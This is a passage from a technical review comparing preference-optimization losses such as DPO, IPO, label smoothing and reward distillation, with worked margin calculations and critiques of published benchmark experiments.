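This is exactly gradient flow on the original hard labels with the ridge penalty (λ/2)|θ − θ_ref|². Under this rule, drifting labels keep every margin finite and, unlike a fixed smoothing rate, adjust to the amount of evidence. In the one-pair example with k/λ = 6.25 and unanimous votes, the margin settles at 1.32 for one vote, 2.99 for ten and 4.85 for a hundred, the same values as under a normal prior with s = 2.5. The label settles at 0.79 for one vote and 0.992 for a hundred.

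The equivalence holds only if the labels start drifting when training begins and their drift rate stays proportional to the learning rate. If the labels change only after the model has fitted them, the predictions they drift towards are already close to 1, so the update has little effect.

POWER-DL scored higher than DPO on two benchmarks in which a language model judges responses. Its largest lead was 11.5 points on Arena-Hard and 13.0 on AlpacaEval 2.0. It also maintained or improved mathematical reasoning in settings where DPO sometimes reduced it sharply. But POWER-DL both changes the labels and replaces DPO's KL penalty with a different regularizer, so these results do not isolate the effect of the moving labels.

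## How does IPO's regularization differ from the statistical remedies?

Firth's correction, priors and label smoothing all modify DPO's logistic loss, while Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) replaces it with a squared error. Azar and colleagues proposed IPO because DPO overfits unanimous labels. Under IPO, the log-ratio gap has a finite optimum on any data, but that optimum reflects a difference in win probability instead of log-odds.

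### From log-odds to win probabilities

Azar and colleagues start from an objective that covers both methods. Let p(y beats y′) be the probability that a person prefers y to y′, and let μ be the distribution that produced the responses in the data. For each prompt, the policy π should maximize

average of Ψ(p(y beats y′)) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y comes from π, y′ comes from μ, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. (The paper writes τ for β.)

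Suppose Ψ is the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), and preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Then Ψ(p(y beats y′)) is r(y) − r(y′). Averaged over y′, this is r(y) minus a constant, so the objective is the one behind DPO. Log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a win probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3, as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.91, and raising it to 1 adds an infinite amount, which no finite β can offset.

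IPO uses the identity, Ψ(q) = q. The reward of a response is then g(y), its average probability of beating a response drawn from μ. This reward lies between 0 and 1, so the KL penalty always matters. As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(g(y)/β), and the log-ratio gap between two responses is

h = (g(y) − g(y′)) / β.

The gap cannot exceed 1/β. Nothing here requires the Bradley-Terry model, so the formula also covers cyclic preferences.

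Suppose two responses are equally common under μ and everyone prefers the first. Each response is compared with itself half the time, which counts as an even contest, so g is ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾ for the first response and ¼ for the second. The gap h between their log-ratios is then 1/(2β), and the margin m = βh is ½. If the reference policy gives each response a probability of 0.5, IPO raises the preferred one to 0.993 at β = 0.1, 0.73 at β = 0.5 and 0.62 at β = 1, while DPO raises it to 1 at every β.

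### The squared loss

Nobody knows g, so IPO fits the gap to the labels directly. Let I be 1 if y beat y′ and 0 otherwise. The loss is the average of (h − I/β)². For a given pair, I averages to p(y beats y′) and not to g(y) − g(y′), but the two losses still have the same minimum. Write h as s(y) − s(y′), where s is the log-ratio of a response. If y and y′ are independent draws from μ, the average of h × I is

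average of s(y)g(y) − s(y′)(1 − g(y′)) = average of s(y)(2g(y) − 1).

Replacing I with g(y) − g(y′) gives the same result, because g averages to one half.

Each recorded pair enters the loss in both orders, once with I = 1 and once with I = 0. Together the two terms are

½(h − 1/β)² + ½h² = (h − 1/(2β))² + constant.

Multiplying by β² turns this into (m − ½)², the form in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). The minimum is the same, but at β = 0.1 the gradient is 100 times smaller, so the two versions need different learning rates under plain gradient descent.

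Expanding the square gives m² − m + ¼, so each label contributes a constant upward push on the margin and a quadratic penalty. The penalty has the same form as the one a normal prior on the margin would add, but IPO adds it once for every label rather than once for the whole pair.

Separation has no special effect on IPO's loss, because a sum of squares always reaches its minimum at finite parameter values. Gradient flow on a single pair gives a margin of m = ½(1 − exp(−2kt)), which is 0.43 at kt = 1, whereas DPO's margin is still growing at kt = 10,000. With many pairs and linearly independent gradient features, IPO finds the shortest parameter change that gives every pair a margin of exactly one half. This solution depends on all the pairs, whereas the maximum-margin direction that DPO approaches depends only on the support pairs.

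### Experiments with three and four actions

Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO without a language model. Their policy chose among three actions, a, b and c, with one free parameter each and a uniform reference policy. They trained it with Adam for 18,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, with nine pairs per batch, and repeated each run with ten random seeds. A parameter can move by about 180 in that many steps, so the runs were easily long enough for DPO to diverge.

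With one comparison for each pair of actions, the data must form either an order (a beats b and c, b beats c) or a cycle (a beats b, b beats c, c beats a). In a cycle, symmetry puts the minimum of both losses at the reference policy. The experiment therefore used the order, which is completely separated. DPO ended up always choosing a, whatever the value of β, while IPO stayed closer to the reference at larger β. IPO's three equal targets can't all be met, because the gap between a and c is the sum of the other two gaps. Its exact optimum is a gap of 1/(3β) for each neighbouring pair and 2/(3β) for a over c.

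| β | Probability of a | Probability of b | Probability of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.964 | 0.034 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

Another experiment included an action, c, that never wins. DPO reduced its probability to zero at every β, and IPO reduced it gradually as β fell. The data set printed in the paper cannot produce this result. It contains one win for a over b, one for b over a, and no comparison with c, so neither loss has any gradient with respect to c's parameter. A third comparison, in which c loses to a, would explain the result. The data would then be quasi-completely separated, and IPO would give c a probability of 0.23 at β = 1 and 0.003 at β = 0.1.

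The last experiment used four actions with known preference probabilities. The first action beats the second 99% of the time but loses to the third and to the fourth 75% of the time. The fourth beats every other action 75% of the time. Azar and colleagues report that at β = 0.1, IPO chose the fourth action and DPO chose the first. They attribute this difference to the extreme 99% preference.

The exact optimum of the DPO loss does not agree with this. If pairs are independent draws from μ, setting the slope of the loss to zero gives, for every response y,

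average over y′ of σ(r(y) − r(y′)) = g(y).

The left side increases with r(y), so DPO and IPO must put the responses' log-ratios in the same order. Under uniform sampling, g is 0.69 for the fourth action and 0.50 for the first, so both losses should give the fourth a higher log-ratio. The margin between these two actions is about 0.85 under DPO and 0.19 under IPO. Unequal sampling of pairs or unfinished training might explain the reported choice.

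### The one-pair example under five losses

For n unanimous labels, the margins are:

| Method | 1 label | 10 labels | 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Firth's correction | 1.10 | 3.04 | 5.30 |
| Normal prior, s = 2.5 | 1.32 | 2.99 | 4.85 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| IPO | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If only k of the n annotators prefer the first response, IPO's loss is k(m − ½)² + (n − k)(m + ½)². Its minimum is at

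m = k/n − ½.

When nine tenths of the annotators prefer the first response, the margins are:

| Method | 9 of 10 | 90 of 100 | 900 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Firth's correction | 1.85 | 2.15 | 2.19 |
| Normal prior, s = 2.5 | 1.90 | 2.16 | 2.19 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 1.52 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| IPO | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Firth's correction and the prior compensate for a shortage of data. They still estimate the log-odds, and their effect fades as labels accumulate. Label smoothing and IPO change the quantity being estimated, so they don't converge to the log-odds even with unlimited labels.

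IPO is close to heavy label smoothing. A margin of 0.5 corresponds to a smoothing rate of ε = 0.38. At that rate, conservative DPO gives a margin of 0.397 when a response wins nine votes out of ten and 0.296 when it wins eight, compared with 0.4 and 0.3 under IPO. A developer who already uses conservative DPO could get nearly the same optimum on isolated pairs by raising ε.

With one label per pair and enough parameters to fit every pair separately, the choice among these finite remedies matters even less. Each remedy gives every pair the same gap, a constant divided by β, so at the optimum the methods differ only in the scale of β. At β = 0.1 the gap is 11 under Firth's correction, 13 under the normal prior, 22 under smoothing and 5 under IPO, but lowering β to 0.023 raises IPO's gap to 22 as well. The methods differ in other ways only if pairs have different numbers of labels, pairs share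 parameters, or training stops before the optimum.

### A family of loss functions

Statisticians have studied many other losses for classification. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that applying any such loss f to the margin gives a preference optimization method. The last column below gives the margin that minimizes each loss on a unanimous pair.

| Loss | f(m) | Existing method | Best margin |
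|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(−m)) | DPO | infinite |
| Exponential | exp(−m) | none | infinite |
| Savage | 1/(1 + exp(m))² | none | infinite |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | SLiC | any m ≥ 1 |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − m)² | none | any m ≥ 1 |
| Squared | (m − 1)² | IPO | 1 |

In this version IPO's target margin is 1 instead of one half, so β must be twice as large to give the same gap.

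Like the logistic loss, the exponential and Savage losses keep falling as m grows, so the estimates diverge under them too. When Tang and colleagues repeated the three-action experiment, the probability of the winning action kept rising under these three losses, while the other three kept the policy from becoming deterministic.

The losses are much more alike close to the reference policy. For small m, any smooth loss is approximately f(0) + f′(0)m + ½f″(0)m², which is a squared loss with its target at −f′(0)/f″(0). For the logistic loss this target is 2, four times the target of ½ in the original version of IPO. The first steps of DPO therefore resemble IPO with β divided by four, and the difference appears only as the margins grow. This helps explain why the losses performed similarly in the paper's language model experiments once β was tuned.

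IPO's quadratic penalty also differs from the KL penalty of the original objective. Tang and colleagues show that the gradient of KL(π ‖ π_ref) equals the gradient of half the squared log-ratio, averaged over responses from the current policy. IPO averages over the responses in the data set instead, so it can hold the gaps on those responses near their targets while the policy moves far from the reference on text it now generates often.

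### One target for every pair

Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, objects that a single target ignores differences between pairs. If 55% of people prefer one response in a pair and 99% prefer one in another, the true log-odds are 0.2 and 4.6. With one label each, IPO's target is 0.5 for both, which exaggerates the weak preference and understates the strong one. The objection is fair, but it also applies to smoothing and Firth's correction when each pair has one label.

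Rho's alternative first trains a reward model, then uses its margins to weight difficult pairs more heavily than easy ones in the DPO loss. The weighting gives finite targets when both labels occur in the right proportions. With only one label per pair, the weight multiplies a loss that keeps falling as the log-ratio gap grows, so the gap still diverges.

IPO can also penalize a large margin that the rest of the data supports. Suppose a model has one coefficient b, and the preferred response scores 1 higher on its feature in one pair and 3 higher in another. IPO minimizes (b − ½)² + (3b − ½)², which gives b = 0.2 and margins of 0.2 and 0.6. The second margin exceeds the target of ½, and the penalty on that excess keeps the first margin below the target. A truncated quadratic loss with the same target would be zero at b = 0.5, with margins of 0.5 and 1.5. The truncated version fits the preferences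 better but provides less control, because it does not limit margins above the target.

Under IPO, the gradient of a mislabelled pair is unbounded. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the pair's influence as bounded, but only its target is. If the other data give the pair a margin of −5, the slope of (m − ½)² has magnitude 11, compared with 0.99 for DPO. IPO is therefore robust to wrong labels only as long as it keeps all the margins small.

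The uniform treatment extends to prompts that the reference policy already handles well. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) proves, under mild assumptions, that a broad class of losses including DPO and IPO cannot improve a policy on some prompts while leaving it unchanged on others where it was already optimal. For example, suppose that 80% of people prefer the first of two responses and that the reference gives it a probability of 0.8. With many labels and β = 1, IPO raises this to 0.84 and DPO to 0.94. This is a fault if the policy should choose responses in proportion to their Bradley-Terry strengths, which is how the paper defines optimal, but the KL-regularized objective is designed to favour the better response more than that.

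The same paper confirms that with a single label per pair, IPO's optimum, unlike DPO's, still moves from the reference policy at large β to the most preferred response at small β. However, this result applies only to the exact optimum of an unrestricted policy. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) shows that constraints such as early stopping or weight decay can break the equivalence between DPO and the original KL-regularized problem, and notes that IPO may have the same difficulty.

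### Which responses the data contain

IPO's reward for a response is its probability of beating a response drawn from μ, so the margin between two responses depends on which responses are in the data and how common each one is. Suppose three responses have Bradley-Terry scores of 2, 1 and 0. IPO's margin between the first two is 0.23 if the data contain only those two, equally often, 0.20 if all three are equally common, and 0.15 if almost every response drawn is the third. DPO's margin is 1 in each case, given enough labels.

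Sampling can even change the ranking. Suppose that 51% of people prefer a to b, 51% prefer a to c, and 99% prefer b to c. A majority prefers a to each alternative, but with uniform sampling g is 0.51 for a and 0.66 for b, so IPO favours b. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that every fixed sampling distribution allows failures of this kind. A distribution that depends on the preferences and gives more weight to better responses can put the majority's choice first. The paper also proves that IPO keeps the correct order under any sampling if the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model or certain similar models.

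These failures are not a reason to choose DPO over IPO. By the earlier argument about the four actions, the two losses order the log-ratios identically when pairs are independent draws from μ, and DPO would also favour b in this example.

IPO's regularization constrains the policy even less on responses that never appear in the data. Azar and colleagues prove that the optimal policy is unique if μ and the reference policy cover the same responses. They also give an example where it is not unique, with three responses of which μ covers only two. As in the earlier three-response example for DPO, every policy with the right gap between the two covered responses is optimal, even one that almost always produces the third. Preference data for language models always resemble this example, since they cover only a few of the astronomically many possible responses to each prompt.

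A smaller gap does limit how far probabilities fall as a side effect of training. In the earlier bag-of-words example, the preferred response starts with a probability of 0.0016. At β = 0.1, that probability falls to 0.00022 under IPO and to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ under smoothing with ε = 0.1. At β = 0.5, IPO's gap is 1, and the probability rises to 0.0022.

### Wrong rankings in the reference policy

The gap IPO aims for may be too small to correct the reference policy. IPO trains the policy towards a log-probability difference between the two responses that equals the reference's difference plus 1/(2β). Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that if the reference favours the rejected response by more than 1/(2β), the policy still ranks the pair wrongly when the IPO loss is zero.

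For instance, suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −51 and the rejected one −45. At β = 0.1, IPO's target gap of 5 reduces the rejected response's advantage from 6 to 1, so it remains e times as likely as the preferred one. IPO would reverse the ranking only if β were below 0.083. With one label and β = 0.1, Firth's correction can reverse an advantage of up to 11, and smoothing with ε = 0.1 can reverse one of up to 22.

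Such cases are common. Chen, Malladi and colleagues found that Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, gave the preferred response the higher total probability in only 46% of test pairs from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. They suggest making the target large enough to correct even the pair that the reference model misranks by the widest margin, or giving each pair a target that depends on that model's log-probabilities.

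In theory, DPO eventually corrects every ranking on separated data because its gap grows without limit, but training usually stops before then. If the reference favours the rejected response by c in log-probability, DPO ranks the pair correctly only once the pair's loss falls below log(1 + exp(−βc)). At β = 0.1, this threshold is 0.44 for c = 6 but 0.0067 for c = 50. Chen, Malladi and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO and found that, at the lowest validation loss, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked training pairs.

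However, a wrong ranking is not necessarily a failure, because any method that keeps the policy close to the reference must leave some rankings unchanged. The relative probability of two long texts is also weak evidence of the quality of what the model usually writes, and Chen, Malladi and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. The result is more useful as a warning about β, since a value that keeps the gaps small also limits how much the labels can change the policy.

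### Response length

IPO's target applies to the total log-probability of each response, whatever its length, so short responses need a much larger change per token. At β = 0.1 the target gap is 5, which training can achieve by raising the preferred response's log-probability by 2.5 and lowering the other's by the same amount. That is an average change of 0.1 per token for responses of 25 tokens, but only 0.005 for responses of 500.

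Long responses can easily overshoot IPO's target gap. If a change of style raises the log-probability of every token in the preferred response by 0.02, a 500-token response gains 10, twice the target, and IPO pushes the gap back down. A 25-token response gains only 0.5 from the same change, and IPO keeps pushing the gap up. Smoothed losses also have fixed targets, so they share this problem. Under plain DPO, length affects how fast the gap grows, but there is no target to overshoot.

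The usual remedy is to divide each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response. According to *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025), the original versions of DPO and IPO do not do this, but SimPO, a newer method, does. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes training the LFM2 language models with a family of length-normalized losses that includes a version of DPO.

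Length normalization requires a new value of β. With β = 0.1, the target gap would be 5 per token, or 1,000 over 200 tokens. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) multiplies β by the average response length, which here gives β = 20 and a gap of 0.025 per token. The paper also shows that adjusting β without normalizing is not enough. In its example, two prompts have the same average response length, preference margins and log-ratio differences per token, but a method that fits a separate scale to each prompt from total log-probabilities gives a larger scale to the prompt whose responses vary more in length. Normalization removes this difference.

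Length normalization weakens IPO's link to the policy it is meant to control. The KL penalty in the original objective uses total log-probabilities, which are also what a language model generates text from. Chen, Malladi and colleagues note that it is unclear how to sample from a length-normalized likelihood.

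## What do experiments comparing DPO, IPO and smoothed losses show?

In published comparisons on language models, IPO does much better than DPO after long training but about as well after one pass through the data. Few of these studies report log-ratios, and most changed something besides the loss, so their scores alone cannot show whether diverging log-ratios caused the difference.

### Distillation from an explicit reward model

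Fisch and colleagues propose a way to bring back the reward model without returning to reinforcement learning. They first train a reward model r on the preference pairs. They then train the policy so that its margin on any two responses matches the difference between their rewards, by minimizing the average of

(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) − βh)²,

where h is the log-ratio gap between y₁ and y₂. They call this reward model distillation. The second step doesn't use the labels, so it also works on unlabelled pairs, and developers can compute all the rewards once in advance. The reward model can be larger than the policy. If the rewards are finite and the pairs cover every possible response, the best policy under this loss is the one that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty. No real data set has such coverage.

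IPO is the special case of distillation in which the reward difference is always 1. At β = 0.1, it gives every pair a gap of 10, whereas distillation gives a gap of 3 to a pair whose rewards differ by 0.3 and a gap of 20 to a pair whose rewards differ by 2. Like the two-stage method, distillation keeps the gaps moderate only if the rewards are moderate. Its targets never conflict, because reward differences add up, but IPO's equal targets can. Fisch and colleagues show that if the data contain the labels a over b and b over c, adding the label a over c shrinks IPO's gap between a and c by a third, although the new label agrees with the other two.

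The pessimistic version allows for errors in the reward model. It takes a set of plausible reward models and looks for the policy whose improvement over the reference, minus the KL penalty, is largest under the least favourable of them. Let π_r be the best policy for reward r. Since r equals β log(π_r/π_ref) plus a constant, the average reward under π_r exceeds the average under the reference by

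β KL(π_r ‖ π_ref) + β KL(π_ref ‖ π_r).

The KL penalty removes the first term and leaves β KL(π_ref ‖ π_r), so the least favourable reward model is the one whose best policy lies closest to the reference. The pessimistic method chooses that policy. (The proof swaps a maximum and a minimum, which strictly requires the set to include every weighted average of its reward models. A set of a few separate models does not include them.) In practice, Fisch and colleagues use the smallest distillation loss over the set and add the penalty γ KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ).

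### Training data with a length bias

Fisch and colleagues tested these methods on TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with summaries and human preferences between them. They trained a reward model on the human preferences, then used it as an oracle to replace every human label. Because the new labels came from scores, a model free to give each summary any score could separate the data. They evaluated each policy by the average reward the oracle assigned to its summaries.

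The oracle prefers the longer summary in 61% of pairs. Fisch and colleagues drew training sets of 30,000 pairs in which this share ranged from 20% to 80%, so some sets taught the policy to prefer short summaries even though the oracle more often prefers longer ones. All models started from PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, and the policies trained for about five epochs. They tried seven values of β from 0.01 to 100 for DPO and a similarly wide range for IPO. They chose the settings and the best checkpoint (saved copy of the model) for each method using validation data.

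When the longer summary won at most half of the training pairs, every method that used distillation beat both DPO and IPO, with p-values below 0.01. An ensemble of five reward models, each trained on a subset with a different length bias, generally did best. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the pairs, distillation from a single reward model did best and significantly beat both DPO and IPO. Fisch and colleagues claim no significant advantage at 60%, the share closest to the oracle's 61%.

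Finite targets alone do not explain these results. IPO has a finite target and still performed worse than distillation, as did pessimistic DPO, which adds the same KL penalty to the ordinary DPO loss. Pessimistic DPO is the closest method to label smoothing in the experiment. In a simplified analysis that holds the preferred response's probability fixed, its optimal margin is log(α − 1), where a larger α means a weaker penalty. Label smoothing with ε = 1/α has the same optimum. Distillation, unlike IPO and pessimistic DPO, gives each pair its own target, which probably accounts for much of its advantage.

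The experiment could not have shown DPO collapsing late in training, because it selected the best checkpoint, which amounts to early stopping. Fisch and colleagues plotted log-likelihoods during training for DPO and their own methods, but not for IPO. The pessimistic penalty slowed both the fall in the probability of the training responses and the growth of the KL divergence from the reference, but pessimistic DPO did not match the rewards of the distillation methods.

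The best β also depended on the training data and was higher when short summaries won more often. The policy therefore did better when it stayed closer to the reference policy if the labels disagreed with the oracle. A comparison at a single β could therefore have favoured different methods on different training sets.

On data without an added bias, distillation made little difference. Fisch and colleagues trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data and asked Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a Google language model, to compare the responses. They did not include IPO in this experiment.

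| Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO against the starting model | 64.2% | 1.0% | 34.8% |
| Distillation against the starting model | 65.6% | 1.0% | 33.3% |
| Ensemble against the starting model | 65.8% | 1.3% | 32.9% |
| Distillation against DPO | 48.2% | 3.6% | 48.2% |
| Ensemble against DPO | 49.7% | 3.4% | 46.9% |

### DPO and IPO in a long run

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov's *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (2025) provides the clearest evidence that the choice of loss matters. They trained T5-large (770 million parameters) on TL;DR for 20,000 steps of 32 pairs, which is nearly seven epochs if they used the full training set of about 93,000 comparisons. At regular intervals, they used Gemini 1.0 Ultra to compare the policy's summaries with those of the starting model.

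Summary quality improved at a similar rate under DPO and IPO at first, and peaked at around step 2,000 under both. It then collapsed under DPO but stayed near its peak under IPO. The log-likelihoods of both preferred and rejected responses fell sharply under DPO but only mildly under IPO.

Agarwal and colleagues also report the average gap in the last batch. They ran each loss a second time without the reference policy, so the gap is the difference in log-probability between the two responses. The margins below are the gaps multiplied by β, which was 0.1 for the logistic loss and 0.5 for the squared loss.

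| Loss | Reference policy | Gap | Margin | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | yes | 73.2 | 7.3 | 0.00066 |
| Logistic | no | 72.9 | 7.3 | 0.00068 |
| Squared (IPO) | yes | 4.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Squared | no | 4.9 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

A gap of 73 is expected on separated data after long training. With the same β and ε = 0.1, conservative DPO would have its optimum at a gap of 22. The gap was the same size with and without the reference policy, and the logistic loss collapsed in both cases. Leaving out the reference policy made the squared loss slightly but consistently worse.

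The curvature column links the experiment to a theorem in the same paper. Let π* be the policy that minimizes the expected loss, and suppose that training comes within δ of that minimum. Then the average of KL(π* ‖ π) is at most

√(δ/c) + √(Cδ/c) + ½ exp(H) Cδ/c.

Here c is the curvature of the loss, C measures how well the data cover the responses that π* produces, and H is the largest gap between log-ratios. The squared loss has constant curvature. The logistic loss has curvature σ(m)σ(−m), which shrinks like exp(−m) as the margin m grows, so two policies with very different large margins can have nearly the same loss. With the measured values in place of H and c, the last term is more than 10³³ times larger for DPO than for IPO at the same δ and C.

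The theorem assumes that all gaps are bounded, so it cannot describe the limit of training on separated data. Agarwal and colleagues also concede that the squared loss corresponds to a less realistic model of preferences than Bradley-Terry, because it makes the probability of a preference linear in the reward difference. In their experiment, the stability of the squared loss mattered more than this lack of realism.

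Several details weaken the conclusion that the growing gap caused the collapse. The learning rate rose for the first 2,000 steps and then stayed constant, so DPO's decline began just as the learning rate reached its maximum. That maximum was 0.0001, 100 times the rate Fisch and colleagues used, and the optimizer was Adafactor, which rescales gradients much as Adam does. The judge's instructions specified "very short and high quality summaries", so DPO would have scored lower if it produced longer texts. Agarwal and colleagues only suspect that the falling log-likelihoods caused the collapse.

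The tuning covered only three values of β (0.1, 0.5 and 1), the same for each loss. DPO did best at 0.1, although a larger β would normally have kept its gap smaller. IPO did about equally well at all three values, which set its target gaps at 10, 2 and 1. Its reported gap of 4.7 at β = 0.5 is more than twice the target of 2, perhaps because one batch of 32 pairs is a small sample or because IPO could not meet all its targets at once. All the runs included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.005, which was too weak to prevent DPO's collapse.

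### One-epoch benchmark comparisons

Most comparisons of DPO and IPO use short runs and score only the finished model. *Preference Tuning LLMs with Direct Preference Optimization Methods* (Rasul, Beeching and colleagues at Hugging Face, January 2024) compared DPO, IPO and KTO, a method that learns from responses individually marked as good or bad. The team trained two 7-billion-parameter models for one epoch at values of β from 0.01 to 0.9, and scored them on MT-Bench, a set of conversations in which GPT-4 grades the answers. IPO did poorly at first. After consulting IPO's developers, the team changed its code to average the log-probabilities over the tokens of each response instead of summing them. IPO then matched DPO, and both beat KTO.

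Averaging makes IPO's target a gap of 1/(2β) per token, which is 50 at β = 0.01, where IPO did best. Ordinary runs don't come close to this gap, because it would shift the odds by a factor of e⁵⁰ for every token. This far below the target, the squared loss is almost linear, so it pushes every pair's gap up with nearly constant strength. The comparison therefore shows that this loss works about as well as DPO's over one epoch, but it barely tests IPO's ability to limit the gap.

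The most widely cited tables come from Meng, Xia and Chen, who introduced SimPO in 2024. SimPO drops the reference policy, averages log-probabilities over tokens and requires the preferred response's score to exceed the other's by a fixed margin. Meng and colleagues trained for one epoch and tuned each competing method separately. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) reuses their scores and adds its own method, Bregman preference optimization (BPO). All the models were trained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a version of UltraFeedback adapted to it.

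| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.0% | 25.3% | 22.3% |
| SLiC | 33.9% | 32.5% | 29.3% |
| KTO | 34.1% | 32.1% | 27.3% |
| DPO | 48.2% | 47.5% | 35.2% |
| IPO | 46.8% | 42.4% | 36.6% |
| SimPO | 53.7% | 47.5% | 36.5% |
| BPO with SimPO | 55.9% | 51.5% | 38.0% |

In both benchmarks, GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. Arena-Hard has only 500 questions, so a win rate near 36% has a standard error of about 2 points, and IPO's lead over DPO there could easily be chance. On AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 questions, DPO's raw win rate is 5 points higher than IPO's, but adjusting for length reduces the gap to 1.4 points. This suggests that the IPO model wrote shorter answers and that much of DPO's advantage came from length.

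The training data affected the scores more than the choice between DPO and IPO did. An earlier SimPO model, trained on an older version of the data set, had a length-controlled win rate of 44.7%, 9 points lower than the newer model's.

These tables contain no log-ratios, so they don't show how far each method moved from the reference model. They do show that a finite target is not enough for a good score. SLiC's loss stops increasing a pair's margin once it reaches the target, yet SLiC scored much worse than DPO after one epoch.

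### Losses that push harder than DPO

If large margins were harmful even in short runs, a loss that increased them faster than DPO should perform worse. Kim and colleagues tested several such losses, though they designed them for a different purpose. They treat preference optimization as estimating a ratio of probabilities. Statisticians have many methods for this, and each gives a loss with the same optimum as DPO, provided the data is unlimited and the policy is flexible enough.

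The losses behave very differently on a single unanimous pair. Two of them, named KLIEP and LSIF after the statistical methods behind them, can be written in terms of the margin as follows:

| Loss | Formula | Upward push at m = 0 | Upward push at m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + exp(−m)) | 0.5 | 0.047 |
| KLIEP | exp(−m) − m | 2 | 1.05 |
| LSIF | exp(−2m) − 2 exp(m) | 4 | 40 |

As the margin grows, the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the margin shrinks toward zero in magnitude, while KLIEP's never falls below 1 and LSIF's eventually grows exponentially. On separated data, the KLIEP and LSIF losses, like the robust DPO loss, have no lower bound.

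Kim and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data with the same β, learning rate and batch size for every loss, following the original DPO experiments. GPT-4 compared the trained models' responses with the preferred responses in the data. DPO and KLIEP each won 48.5% of the time, and LSIF won 50.5%. The outputs of KLIEP and LSIF were also slightly more varied by one measure, with an average entropy of about 2.9, compared with about 2.8 for DPO.

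The best loss in the family won 57.0% of comparisons and had an entropy of 3.0. It has a parameter λ, and its upward push is

(exp(−(1 + λ)m) + exp(λm)) / 4.

This equals DPO's push at the start of training. For negative λ the push fades as the margin grows, and for positive λ it eventually increases. Kim and colleagues found that win rate and entropy both improved as λ rose from −0.5, up to a point. They also found that larger values of λ spread the margins more widely, which they think contributed to the improvement.

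On TL;DR with GPT-J (6 billion parameters), the same loss won 61.0% of comparisons against the preferred summaries, and DPO won 47.0%. Faster growth of the margins did no visible harm in these runs. The evidence is modest, however, because every reported win rate is a multiple of half a percentage point, which is consistent with only 200 comparisons per rate and would mean a standard error of about 3.5 points.

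### Fitting the labels and ranking responses

Mohri and Zhong (2026) compare how well different losses fit preference labels in *Mind the Gap*. They trained Llama-3-8B on the Helpful and Harmless data with low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. With each loss, the model had to rank the pairs correctly with a fixed margin of 1. Over five runs, the average final accuracy was 71.6% for DPO, 94.5% for IPO and 99.7% for a cubic hinge loss, which penalizes the cube of any shortfall from the target.

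The last two figures almost certainly describe pairs the model trained on, since people do not agree often enough about such responses for anyone to predict 99.7% of new labels. In the same paper, DPO's accuracy on the more distinct test pairs from UltraFeedback was 76.6%. (Mohri and Zhong did not test IPO there.)

On this reading, the experiment is direct evidence that preference data can be nearly separable in practice. The added matrices have rank 8 and, if they cover all of the model's linear layers, contain about 21 million parameters, or more than 100 for each of the 170,000 dialogues in the full data set. Training these matrices was enough to fit nearly every label, including the many that must be wrong or arbitrary.

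Mohri and Zhong explain the order of the three losses by how strongly each one corrects a badly ranked pair. The gradient is bounded for the logistic loss, grows with the error for the squared loss, and grows with the square of the error for the cubic loss. They regard a faster fit as an advantage because they aim to rank responses correctly. With noisy labels, a faster fit also means learning the wrong labels faster. DPO stopped at 71.6% because its run ended too early, so this result is not evidence that it could not separate the data.

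Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, also judge methods by whether the policy ranks the preferred response first. They show that the KL-regularized objective has a limit similar to the one described earlier for IPO. Its optimum leaves a pair wrongly ranked if the reference policy favours the rejected response by more than the reward difference divided by β. They also argue that DPO may get stuck before it corrects such a pair, because its gradient weakens as the policy approaches the correct ranking.

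The gradient weakens more for pairs in which the preferred response starts at a larger disadvantage in log-probability. At β = 0.1, the gradient weight falls from 0.5 to 0.35 by the time DPO has overcome a disadvantage of 6, but to 0.0067 by the time it has overcome a disadvantage of 50.

### Why the comparisons disagree

IPO clearly beats DPO in one experiment, roughly matches it in several others and loses to it on one benchmark. Much of the disagreement between experiments may come from how long the runs lasted and how the researchers chose the final model.

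| Study | Training length | IPO log-probabilities | Reported gaps | IPO compared with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
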